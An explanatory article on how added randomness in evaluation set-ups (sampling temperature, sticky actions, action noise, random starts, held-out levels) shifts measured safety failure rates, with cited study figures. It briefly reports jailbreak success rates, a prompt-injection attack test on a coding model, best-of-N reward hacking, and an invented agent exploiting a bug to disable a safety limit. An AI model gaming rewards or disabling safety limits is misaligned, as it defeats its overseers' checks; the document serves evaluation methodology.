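# How injected randomness in evaluation protocols changes measured safety failure rates

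## What is a safety failure rate, and where does chance enter it?

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something unsafe. The evaluator runs the system many times and divides the number of unsafe runs by the total to get a failure rate. For a chatbot, this might be the share of harmful requests it helps with, and for a self-driving program, the share of simulated drives that end in a crash. Developers use failure rates when deciding whether to release a system, and outsiders use them to compare systems. But the rate also depends on how the test is set up, and much of the set-up consists of deciding what to leave random, what to fix, and what randomness to add.

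In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta language model trained to refuse them. When the model always chose the most probable next word and answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests, or about five. When it chose its words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Both figures are correct. The model, the requests and the rule for what counted as harmful stayed the same, but the way of choosing words and the number of tries both changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

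### Agents, language models and judges

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that has learned by trial and error to act in an environment, often a simulator. At each step it observes its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment changes in response. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, and one run from start to end is an episode. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied two such agents. One drove a car round a simulated track and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell. Each driving episode used a newly generated track, and each humanoid episode began from a random standing pose.

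A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It starts from a prompt, the text that a user or evaluator supplies, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The software can draw each token at random according to the probabilities, after a number called the sampling temperature has flattened or sharpened them. It can also always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding or "temperature zero". A run of the model may be a single response, a whole conversation or a long task with tools.

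Software usually gets its randomness from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same stream.

A person or a program must then decide whether a run was unsafe. For the simulated car, a line of code can check for contact with a wall. Text is harder to judge, and the judge may be a person, a rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model with grading instructions. Angell and colleagues used a model that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 could have given higher rates for the same responses.

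### The failure rate as an average

The failure rate is the probability that a run of the system ends in behaviour that the evaluator has defined as unsafe, for a stated distribution of situations and stated settings. Uesato and colleagues write it as p = E[c(X, Z)], where X is the starting condition and Z collects every source of chance in the agent and its environment. Splitting Z into its parts, and adding the judge and the settings, gives a version that also fits language models:

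p = E[ c(X, A, W, J; φ) ]

- X is the starting situation, which for an agent is the initial state and for a language model the prompt. It comes from a distribution D, which fixes the situations that can occur and how often each one does.
- A stands for the system's own random choices, such as the draw of each token.
- W is chance in the environment: a gust of wind in a simulator, or a web page that fails to load while a model is using a browser. A single question to a chatbot may involve none.
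- J is chance in the judge.
- φ (phi) stands for the settings that stay the same in every run, such as the temperature and the maximum length of a response.
- c equals 1 if the judge labels the run unsafe and 0 if it does not.
- E means the average over X, A, W and J, with each combination weighted by its probability.

This average can be taken in two stages. Averaging over everything except the prompt gives the per-prompt failure probability, which is the chance that a given prompt, asked once under these settings, gets an unsafe response. Averaging those probabilities over all the prompts then gives p, which doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. A failure rate of 1% can come from a hundred prompts that each fail one time in a hundred, or from one prompt that always fails and ninety-nine that never do. A developer would want to know which, since the single bad prompt may need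 only a narrow repair.

Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from a test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* on the distinction between p and its estimate. They study jailbreaking, the attempt to get round a model's refusals, and argue that people can compare two reported success rates only if the quantities behind them are comparable. An estimate can be wrong by chance. If a system fails in 1% of runs, an evaluator who tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. More runs reduce this error, but they don't help if the test measures a different quantity from the one the evaluator intended.

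A judge's errors can both bias the reported failure rate and add noise to it. Suppose a system truly fails in 1% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags 2% of safe responses. By the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for judge error, the reported rate will average 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, however many runs the evaluator does. False alarms make up a larger share of the reported rate when real failures are rarer. Noise can come from a judge model that samples above temperature zero, since it may label the same response differently on two occasions, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, traced some apparent changes in the tested models' behaviour to the judge alone.

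The distribution D also needs more care than it usually gets, because an evaluator may want to know how a system does on a benchmark's fixed list of test items or on the much larger population of similar items that the list represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, draws this distinction for tests of accuracy, and the distinction applies equally to safety tests. The same results can be used to estimate both, but a claim about the wider population needs wider error bars because chance also affected which items were included in the benchmark, and running each prompt another hundred times does not reduce that source of error.

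### Chance in use and chance in the test

Some of this randomness exists whenever people use the system. Users phrase the same request in different ways, other drivers do unexpected things, and many chat products sample their tokens. A little randomness can remain even when evaluators try to remove it. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) observe in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* that some models vary their answers even at temperature zero with a fixed seed. One cause is batching, in which a provider processes several requests together.

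Injected randomness is chance that the evaluator adds to a test and that isn't present when the system is in ordinary use. Sampling at temperature 1.0, for example, is injected randomness if the product decodes greedily, but not if the product itself runs at 1.0. A random starting pose is injected if the real robot always starts in the same pose. Evaluators can also remove chance that users will encounter, such as by decoding greedily when they test a product that samples.

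Uesato and colleagues assume that the experimenter can neither observe nor control Z, which is reasonable for a car on a real road. An evaluator who uses a simulator, or runs a language model on their own computer, can control nearly all of Z and so must decide how to handle it.

Memorisation is one reason to add randomness. If a simulator is deterministic and every episode begins in the same state, the same actions always lead to the same outcome. An agent can then score perfectly by replaying a fixed sequence, without reacting to anything it observes, and a small disturbance would expose this. Contamination is a rough counterpart in language models. A model whose training data included the test items may do better on them than on new ones. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, warns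 evaluators about contamination. Rewording the prompts is at least a partial check.

Evaluators also add randomness to vary the prompts, since a few hundred prompts in one fixed phrasing have to represent everything users will type. They also repeat runs with fresh randomness to get error bars, which show how far the measured rate could move by chance. The NAAIMES guidance, which mainly concerns capability tests, recommends several trials per item for this purpose.

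The reason to remove chance is repeatability. An engineer checking whether yesterday's change made a model safer wants the rest of the test to stay the same, and an outsider who reruns a published test wants to get the published number. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that fixing the seed or averaging over many answers does not change the expected score, while other ways of reducing noise, such as lowering the temperature, do. This is because a seed only selects one draw of A, whereas the temperature is part of φ, and changing φ can change p. Greedy decoding may therefore give an evaluator nearly the same number every time, but that number can still be wrong for a product that samples.

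### The target rate

The target rate is the failure rate that the evaluator wants to know, usually the rate under the conditions in which people will use the system. A test understates failures if its reported rate is below the target and overstates them if it is above.

One system can have several target rates. For example, a chatbot might give an unsafe answer to a certain request with probability 0.1% each time, independently of earlier tries. If a million people each ask once, about a thousand will get an unsafe answer, and the target rate is 0.1%. If one person who wants the unsafe answer asks a thousand times, the relevant run is the whole series of tries, and the target rate is the chance that at least one succeeds, which is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An evaluator who reports only 0.1% leaves out the risk posed by the persistent user, and one who reports only 63% overstates the risk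 to the ordinary user by a factor of more than 600.

The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and treat the two as roughly equal. The expected number is one a day, but the probability is only about 63%, because some days have more than one harmful output and others have none. The approximation works only when the expected number is far below one.

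The same choice of target arises in real evaluations. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker planted malicious instructions in coding tasks and had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reported that, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and that the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. It also cautioned that real attackers rarely get so many attempts, because repetition raises the chance of detection. If that is right, the scenario count overstates the danger from a typical attacker, though it may be close to the target for a patient attacker who can practice undetected.

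For the Llama figures, 1.6% is the natural target if people will ask once and the product decodes greedily, and 74.0% is the natural target if an attacker can make 10,000 tries at temperature 1.0. Neither figure fits a person who asks once at temperature 1.0. Taken alone, the 74.0% is compatible with an average failure probability per request as low as 0.0074%, if each affected request drew exactly one harmful answer in its 10,000 tries, or as high as 74%. Under the NAAIMES guidance, evaluators should keep the test as close as is practical to the conditions of use, which in effect means choosing the target before the settings.

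Tests of agents and language models often use five conventions for handling chance, each of which acts on a particular part of the formula. Sticky actions add chance to W by making the environment repeat the agent's previous action, with a fixed probability at each step, instead of carrying out the new one. Random starts widen D by beginning each episode from a randomly drawn state instead of always the same one. The choice of sampling temperature changes φ by controlling how often a language model departs from its most probable tokens. Rewording widens D for language models by replacing a prompt with others that keep its meaning and intent. The choice of seeds does not change p, only which random draws the evaluator sees.

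## Do sticky actions and action noise reveal unsafe behaviour or cause it?

Sticky actions were introduced to fix a problem with a games benchmark. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, and researchers have used it to compare reinforcement-learning agents since 2013. The console had no source of random numbers, so game programmers relied on the player for unpredictability. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that a game advanced its number generator once per frame, even on the title screen, so the numbers depended on how long the player waited before pressing start. A program that always starts on the same frame gets the same game every time, so an agent can score well by replaying a memorised sequence of actions.

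Hausknecht and Stone looked for a disturbance that would expose agents that memorise action sequences without harming other agents. They compared a memorising agent, which had evolved on the unmodified games, with one that had evolved with 0.5% of its actions randomised. They tested both on 61 games with random idle frames at the start, with random actions throughout, and with random repeats of the agent's last action. Random actions drastically reduced the memorising agent's scores, even at a rate of 0.5% per frame. Random repeats were just as effective against it and had very little effect on the other agent, while idle starts hurt both. Neither agent was trained further, so the drop in scores came from the change in the test.

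Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommended random action repeats as the standard and named them sticky actions. They set stickiness, the probability of a repeat at each frame, to 0.25. They tested it on the Brute, an algorithm that records every history of screens and actions in a tree and mostly follows the best path it has found, and on DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen. On Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points without stickiness and 308 with it, while DQN went from 3,501 to 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN went from 673 to 687, a change smaller than its spread between runs.

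Those agents had also trained with the noise, because Machado and colleagues averaged scores over the last 100 episodes of training. The Brute had 50 million frames to adapt and still failed. This is good evidence that sticky actions prevent agents from learning by memorisation, but it doesn't show what happens when an evaluator adds the noise only after training.

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents on the game Breakout without noise, then tested them at stickiness 0.25. They lost between 41% and 93% of their reward, while the internal features that carried information about the game stayed nearly the same. Norton concludes that the agents' decisions, but not their representation of the game, depended on exact timing. The agents were unusual in having random image-processing layers that never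 learned, and reward is not a safety measure. Still, the losses are far larger than DQN's 11% on Asterix, so an agent's score after training with noise is a poor guide to how an agent trained without noise will cope with it.

Developers deciding whether to release a particular agent need to know how its failure rate changes when the noise is changed only at test time. Retraining at every noise level measures the training method, since the noise can alter both what the agent learns and how well it carries out what it has learned.

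### How the kinds of action noise differ

Under sticky actions, the chance that the old action runs for exactly k more frames before the new one takes effect is sᵏ × (1 − s). Machado and colleagues print this formula with s and 1 − s swapped, which at s = 0.25 overstates the chance of a four-frame delay by a factor of 27. The chance of a delay of at least k frames is sᵏ, and the average delay is s/(1 − s), which is a third of a frame at s = 0.25. Atari games run at about 60 frames a second, so this is roughly 6 milliseconds. Many agents choose an action only once every four frames, and the new action then takes effect within those four frames 99.6% of the time.

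With a small probability, random action noise replaces the agent's chosen action with one drawn from all the legal actions. The replacement can be something no sensible agent would do in that position, whereas a sticky action always repeats one the agent chose a moment earlier.

With random frame skips, each action starts at once but lasts for a random number of frames, during which the agent can't react. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, point out that a frame skip has a maximum length, whereas a sticky action can in theory repeat any number of times. An evaluator can therefore, in principle, check every possible frame skip and prove that none leads to a failure. With sticky actions, a behaviour that is safe only if a command takes effect by a deadline always has some chance of failing. For example, one of their 43 safety properties for Atari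 games requires the player in Assault not to overheat the gun. Without noise, an agent can satisfy it by waiting until the last frame before overheating to stop firing. With sticky actions, the game may repeat "fire" after the agent has stopped choosing it, which would overheat the gun.

Machado and colleagues use the game Q*bert to compare kinds of noise. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the side. Under sticky actions, a careful agent can choose "do nothing" before it lands on an edge cube, and the previous hop action will very probably have stopped repeating by the time it lands. If the environment instead imposes a random delay, the previous action continues until the delay ends, whatever the agent chooses, and may carry it off the edge. A random action can also send it off the edge in a single frame. An agent that plays well has to visit edge cubes,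 so some of its deaths under random delays or random actions are unavoidable.

Published names for the noise aren't always reliable. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark of Atari games with several types of added randomness, describes sticky actions as repeats of the previous action. But its formula for sticky actions replaces the chosen action with a draw that doesn't depend on the previous one, which is random action noise. The two can produce very different failure rates, so a report needs to give the rule as well as its name.

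### Three illustrations

The following cases are illustrations with invented agents.

Suppose an agent walks towards an edge, one step per frame, and chooses to stop when it has k frames left. It keeps choosing to stop until the environment executes that action. Without noise it never falls. At stickiness 0.25 it falls only if the environment repeats the old action in all k frames, which has probability 0.25ᵏ. That is 25% for an agent that leaves itself one frame, 6.25% for two frames, 0.4% for four and about one in a million for ten. The noise separates cautious agents from reckless ones that would score the same without it. But if the real system always executes actions immediately, even the one-frame agent has a target rate of zero, and the noisy test overstates its failures.

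Another agent walks 100 steps beside a drop and never makes a mistake. The evaluator adds random actions, which give the agent a 1% chance of going over the edge at each step. It survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, so it falls in 63% of episodes, and the noise causes every fall. Sticky actions would have had no effect, because the agent chooses "forward" at every step and would only be repeating the same action.

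Sticky actions can also hide unsafe behaviour. Suppose an agent has found a sequence of 20 exactly timed actions, each different from the one before, that exploits a bug and disables a safety limit. It tries this once in every episode. With stickiness 0.25, all 20 actions arrive on time with probability 0.75²⁰, so the test measures a failure rate of about 0.3%. If the deployed system executes commands exactly, the target rate is 100%. Machado and colleagues mention that agents can exploit bugs in Q*bert with a perfectly timed sequence, and they consider preventing this an advantage of stickiness. That makes sense when testing playing skill, but a safety evaluator may need to find the exploit.

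An evaluator with a simulator can separate the failures that noise adds from those it removes by running each episode twice from the same start and seeds, once with noise and once without. The change in the failure rate is the share of episodes that fail only with noise minus the share that fail only without it. If the rate hardly changes, noise may have no effect, or it may add about as many failures as it removes.

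Whether an added failure counts as revealed or caused depends on which failure rate the evaluation is meant to estimate. The test has revealed the failure if the disturbance that triggers it also occurs in use at about the tested frequency, since users would then encounter it too, but otherwise the evaluator has caused it.

### Violations measured with and without noise

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) trained agents without external noise, then compared them at test time with and without a random error added to every action. One task was to keep a motorised pendulum from tipping more than 90° from upright. The reward favoured a lean of 40°, which was further than the motor could hold, so a high score required leaning close to the point where the motor could no longer stop the pendulum from falling.

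The agents differed in one training setting, a bonus for keeping their choices random. Fewer actions are safe near a dangerous boundary, which leaves less room for random choice, so agents with a larger bonus learned to stay further away. In the test, each agent chose its most likely action, and the software added an error drawn uniformly from −ε to ε to that action, on a motor with a range of −2 to 2. Massiani and colleagues trained 25 agents at each bonus level and tested each agent for 100 episodes. The table gives the average share of episodes in which the pendulum tipped too far.

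| Randomness bonus in training | ε = 0 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.4 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 27% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% |

Without noise, no group fails in any episode. At ε = 1.0, the agents with the smallest bonus fail in 84% of episodes, while the other three groups almost never fail. The noise reveals a real difference, since the agents with the smallest bonus do lean closer to the limit. But 84% would be their actual failure rate only if their motor had errors of up to half its full strength, drawn afresh at every step.

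Noise can also reverse a ranking. In a second task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without losing its posture. Without noise, agents with a bonus of 0.1 failed in 7% of episodes and those with a bonus of 1.0 failed in 11%. At ε = 0.5, which is a quarter of the full torque range in both directions, the rates were 69% and 17%. Results varied widely between training runs, so the gap without noise may be chance, but the much larger gap with noise is less likely to be. Part of the improvement came from agents that had learned to stand still, which avoids failure but doesn't accomplish the task. A failure rate measured under noise should therefore come with a measure of whether the system still does its job.

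*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) used the other design. Its method trains simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region, and the main safety measure is the number of falls during training. The paper compared falls at action noise of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, retraining the agents at each level. A difference between levels could come from noise knocking the robot over, slower learning, or the agent learning a more careful gait. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method averaged 866 falls in the main experiments with a standard deviation of 718 across ten seeds, so a difference of a few hundred falls between two noise levels could easily be due to chance.

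Daneshmand and colleagues froze the finished policies and ran them with the recovery controller switched off, though for a different purpose. Freezing a policy and changing only the action noise would isolate the noise's effect in the same way.

It also matters where in the system the noise enters. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), the learner picks from a set of controller settings instead of commanding the machine directly, and every setting is designed to keep the machine's attitude, position and velocity within limits. The evaluation compared a learner that always took its preferred setting with ones that chose at random 10%, 30% or 100% of the time. There were no violations in any condition, but moving from 10% to fully random choice lowered the average reward from −1,914 to −2,353 and raised the number of switches between settings from 206 to 987.

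This is good evidence that the learner's mistakes can't cause a violation as long as the set of settings is sound. The argument rests mainly on how the set was built, because 40 runs without a violation would, by themselves, be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence. The result doesn't cover faulty motors, because a motor error happens after the safe setting has been chosen and could push the machine past its limits however good the choice was.

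### Sampled actions and mean actions

The noise discussed so far comes from outside the agent, but many policies are themselves random. For a robot with continuous controls, a policy commonly outputs a mean and a spread for each motor command. During training, the software samples each command from that distribution so that the agent explores. In a test, the evaluator can keep sampling or always execute the mean. Massiani and colleagues observe that developers often deploy the most likely action after training. For a bell-shaped distribution, that action is the mean. Sampling when testing such a product therefore injects randomness that the deployed product doesn't have.

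A small spread can have a large effect over a long episode. Suppose the mean command is always safe and a command is fatal only if it lands more than three standard deviations to one side. A random draw does so 0.135% of the time. Over 1,000 independent steps, an agent that samples its commands has a 74% chance of failing, while one that executes the mean never fails.

Taking the mean of a policy's actions isn't always safer than sampling from them. A policy might avoid an obstacle by steering left half the time and right half the time, and the mean of the two is straight ahead, into the obstacle. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a different argument for sampling. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data may wrongly rate an action missing from that data as both safe and rewarding. If the action carries a safety penalty of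 10, a deterministic policy takes it every time and incurs the full 10. A random policy that takes it half the time, and otherwise picks harmless actions, incurs 5 on average. In the paper's experiments, policies with random outputs did much better than deterministic ones. But the experiments compared two kinds of policy, so they don't measure how much the failure rate of one finished policy would change if it stopped sampling.

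Some robots sample several actions and then choose among them. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, on 60 simulated tasks, each run ten times. When the robot executed a single random sample at each decision, it broke at least one safety constraint in 10.3% of episodes. When it drew 75 samples and used a perfect simulator to choose the best, the rate was 4.5%. With simulators that contained deliberate errors, the rate was 9.1%.

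In the banana-placing task, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 50 with a flawed simulator raised violations from four episodes in ten to eight in ten, even though the model, the tasks and the safety rules stayed the same. The number of samples and the rule for choosing among them are thus part of the settings φ, and a violation rate measured with one selection rule can't be used as the rate for another. A single run per task would have recorded the banana task as either safe or unsafe, when the two outcomes were about equally likely.

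An evaluator can remove the policy's own randomness while adding noise to the machine. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, using Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots that must avoid hazards. They added action noise of 0.05 in both training and evaluation, and tested agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, on their mean action. This setup suits a robot whose software always computes the same command from the same input but whose motors follow it imperfectly. That describes many real machines better than random sampling does.

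### What the test suites do by default

The Atari suite has had sticky actions on by default since version 0.5.0. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the suite, says in its *Environment Specifications* that the developers chose a repeat probability of 0.25 because it was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag. The value is therefore based on human perception and is unrelated to the reliability of any machine. Hausknecht and Stone's results at 0.5% suggest that a much lower value would be enough to catch memorisation.

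The default still depends on which version of a game the evaluator loads. The Farama Foundation lists a 25% probability of repeating the previous action for v0 and v5, and 0% for v4. An older Farama table shows that v0 and v4 also used random frame skips, with each action lasting two, three or four frames, whereas v5 uses a fixed number. An evaluator who moves from v4 to v5 without changing the settings therefore removes random frame skips and adds sticky actions. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, which covers a separate package that includes Atari games, gives a default repeat probability of 0%.

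Sticky actions remain common in research on Atari agents. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses them on ten especially hard games and takes its scores from the last tenth of training, with no separate test phase, so its agents also learned under the noise they were scored on. Safety-Gymnasium lets the experimenter set the action noise, and Lee and colleagues chose 0.05. In Khattar and colleagues' robot-arm study, which used LIBERO-Safety, the variation between runs came from the model's own sampling. A violation rate from one of these suites is hard to interpret unless the report gives the noise settings as well as the suite's name.

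### When action noise is the right test

Sticky actions simulate a common fault, dropped messages on a radio link, because many control systems repeat the last command when a new one fails to arrive. If a drone loses 2% of its messages independently of one another, stickiness of 0.02 per message is the right test. Continuous errors like those in the pendulum experiment simulate motors that deliver slightly more or less force than the software commanded. Uniformly random actions are harder to justify, because few faults make every possible action equally likely. They are mainly useful for finding weak spots.

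*Deep SPI* (2025), a study of methods for improving policies safely, describes stickiness as simulating imperfections of the joystick or of reaction time. Giacobbe and Kroening compare it to a person's inability to hit an exact frame. Their narrower comparison is better, because people take about a fifth of a second, or 12 frames, to react, and stickiness of 0.25 produces a delay that long about once in 17 million actions.

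A test that injects the right kind of fault still gives the wrong failure rate if it injects the fault at the wrong frequency. The agent that orders a stop two frames before the edge falls with probability 6.25% at stickiness 0.25. If the real system repeats a command only 1% of the time, the true probability is 0.01%, and the test overstates it by a factor of 625. This factor grows with the number of repeats that a failure requires, so no single correction works for all failures.

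The failure rate also depends on the length of a step. The agent beside the drop fell in 63% of episodes with 100 steps. If the simulator divided the same walk into 1,000 steps and kept the 1% chance at each one, the agent would almost never survive. Evaluators who take a fault rate from real hardware should measure it per second and convert it to the simulator's step length.

Real faults also tend to cluster, which pushes the error in the opposite direction. Suppose a link drops a quarter of all commands in a single 10-frame outage every 40 frames. An agent that orders a stop four frames before an edge will fall if all four frames lie within the outage. If the agent approaches at a random moment, the probability of this is 7 in 40, or 17.5%. With sticky actions and the same average loss, it would be 0.4%. A test that matches the average fault rate but ignores clustering would miss nearly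 all of these falls.

Barsainyan and colleagues stress that robustness to sticky actions does not guarantee robustness to other uncertainty, such as random events in the environment, rules that change over time or information missing from the screen. Sticky actions affect only whether the agent's decision is carried out, so a robot can pass at any level of stickiness and still fail because a sensor is dirty or because it starts in a position it never encountered in training.

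## What do random starts catch, and what do they miss?

An agent that always starts in the same position may fail from a different one, and adding noise to its actions may never bring it there. Random starts vary how an episode begins, then leave the agent in full control of its actions.

In Atari games, the simplest method makes the agent wait for a random number of frames, up to a maximum the evaluator sets, before its first move. Each frame of waiting is called a no-op, short for "no operation". Human starts put the agent into the middle of a game that a person was playing. Evaluators with more control over the simulator can use random layouts, where software repositions the robot, its goal and the obstacles for each episode. Some simulators generate whole levels from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same walls or roads. The evaluator can then reserve some levels, called held-out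 levels, only for testing.

Machado and colleagues object that no-ops have no effect in some games, such as Freeway, and that the game remains deterministic after the start. The Brute, which memorises action sequences, still does well. If the maximum is 30 no-ops, a deterministic agent can play at most 31 different episodes, so 1,000 runs without a failure would be evidence from at most 31 cases.

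Human starts offer more variety, but someone has to choose the moments, and the choice affects the result. Machado and colleagues give the example of Pong, where an agent can score 21 points in a full game but not from a late start. Late starts can also lower failure rates, because they leave less time for something to go wrong. If an agent has a 0.02% chance of failing at each step, it fails in 18% of full 1,000-step episodes, but in just under 10% of episodes that start halfway through.

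### Agents that had memorised their mazes

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) checked whether random starts and sticky actions can detect memorisation. They built small grid mazes containing objects that gave positive or negative reward. The agent could see the whole maze, and the best possible score was always 2.1. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, each determined by a seed, then tested them on mazes from a separate pool of seeds.

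For some agents, they also randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes. The maze's seed determined the flips, so an object's reward was the same every time an agent trained in that maze. When the chance of a flip was 50%, an object's type did not predict its reward, and an agent could do well only by remembering each maze. These agents served as a check on the tests, because a test that detects memorisation should give them bad scores.

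The table shows average rewards in the simplest mazes for the three agents in each group with the highest training rewards. These agents used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images.

| Mazes in training | Normal rewards, training mazes | Normal rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training mazes | Random rewards, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
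| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four groups had perfect scores on their training mazes, but their scores on new mazes ranged from about zero to perfect. With random rewards, the agents memorised up to 1,000 mazes almost perfectly but learned nothing that helped elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues then tested agents in their training mazes with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25, random starting squares, or both. The agents had trained without either kind of randomness. Those that had memorised their mazes kept high scores in all three tests, although they did badly on held-out mazes.

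Increasing the stickiness didn't help, because agents trained on 10 mazes scored almost the same as agents trained on 10,000 at every level. In one episode at a stickiness of 0.99, an agent trained on 10 mazes still collected nearly the full reward. The noise in that episode repeated the action the agent had proposed one step earlier, so it did little more than delay the agent's actions by one step. Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the last action the environment had executed, which can carry an old action over many steps. At high stickiness, this ruined the scores of well-trained and badly trained agents alike.

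Random starts exposed one agent that had trained on 10 of the hardest mazes. It could solve one of those mazes from the usual square, even with sticky actions, but from a different square it stayed trapped in a corner until time ran out. An agent trained on 10,000 mazes handled the same start easily. But an agent that had memorised 1,000 mazes with random rewards also coped with a new start, and went on to collect the objects that were valuable in that maze. Zhang and colleagues picked these episodes as illustrations, so the episodes show what can happen but not how often.

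This is likely because the maze remains recognisable from a new starting square. The Brute's memory is tied to the exact history of an episode, but a neural network that sees the whole maze can associate the pattern of walls with the places worth visiting. The network has probably passed through most squares while exploring in training, so a random start puts it somewhere familiar. Only a new maze removes the wall pattern that its memory depends on.

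A robot could memorise the hazards in its training rooms in the same way. If an evaluator starts it from random positions in those rooms, it may avoid every hazard but still run into hazards in a new building. Testing more starting positions in the same rooms would not reveal those failures.

The number of training levels needed to prevent this depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues write that agents trained on 100 of the simplest mazes performed similarly on familiar and new mazes, whereas the hardest mazes required more than 1,000. The figure of 100 looks too low, because the best agents trained on 100 simple mazes averaged 2.1 on familiar mazes and 1.2 on new ones. These were small networks from 2018, and the thresholds may be quite different for current agents.

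### Where safety benchmarks get their starts

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the suite of simulated robots, defines an agent's expected cost as an average over a distribution of initial states. Cost is the running total of penalties for unsafe events, such as entering a hazardous area or knocking over a vase. The navigation tasks draw positions for the robot, goal and obstacles from continuous ranges at the start of each episode. An agent almost never sees the same layout twice, so it gains nothing by memorising one.

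The choice of ranges and obstacles still has a large effect. On two levels of a task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals, agents trained only for reward earned almost the same amount, 26.3 and 26.4, but their average cost was 48 on the first level and 159 on the second, which has more obstacles. Ji and colleagues trained separate agents for each level, so the obstacles may not account for the whole difference.

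A new layout from the training distribution tests whether the robot can handle more rooms like those it trained in. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from testing on tasks with a new structure. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot has to respect a speed target, and the evaluation uses held-out targets from the same range as the training targets. The paper describes this as an easier test than structurally new tasks. A violation rate on "unseen" tasks could refer to either kind of test.

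Evaluators can also fail to hold out levels they meant to hold out. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), Tetteh and Fleming trained driving agents in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads from seeds. They compared a standard safety method with one that added signals from an image-recognition model. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its safety cost exceeded four times the permitted budget.

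MetaDrive chooses a scenario by dividing the requested seed by the number of scenarios in its pool and taking the remainder. With the default pool of 100, the test seeds 10000 to 10019 became scenarios 0 to 19, which were inside the training pool. Tetteh and Fleming noticed this and increased the pool to 10,000, but 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves no remainder, so the test seeds still became scenarios 0 to 19. They described these test scenarios as genuinely unseen and reported that the new method reduced catastrophes from 41% to 26% on medium-difficulty roads.

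That September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) reported in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* that all their evaluation seeds were in the training pool. In their new evaluation, the improvement on medium-difficulty roads disappeared.

| Road difficulty | Earlier test, standard method | Earlier test, new method | Later test, standard method | Later test, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30.0% | 35.0% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
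| Medium | 41.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 28.3% | 26.7% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

Both tests used scenarios from the training pool, so the overlap doesn't explain these changes. The later test also used different trained agents, more episodes and fixed traffic. The two papers report different pool sizes for the earlier test, 10,000 scenarios in the June paper and 100 in the September paper.

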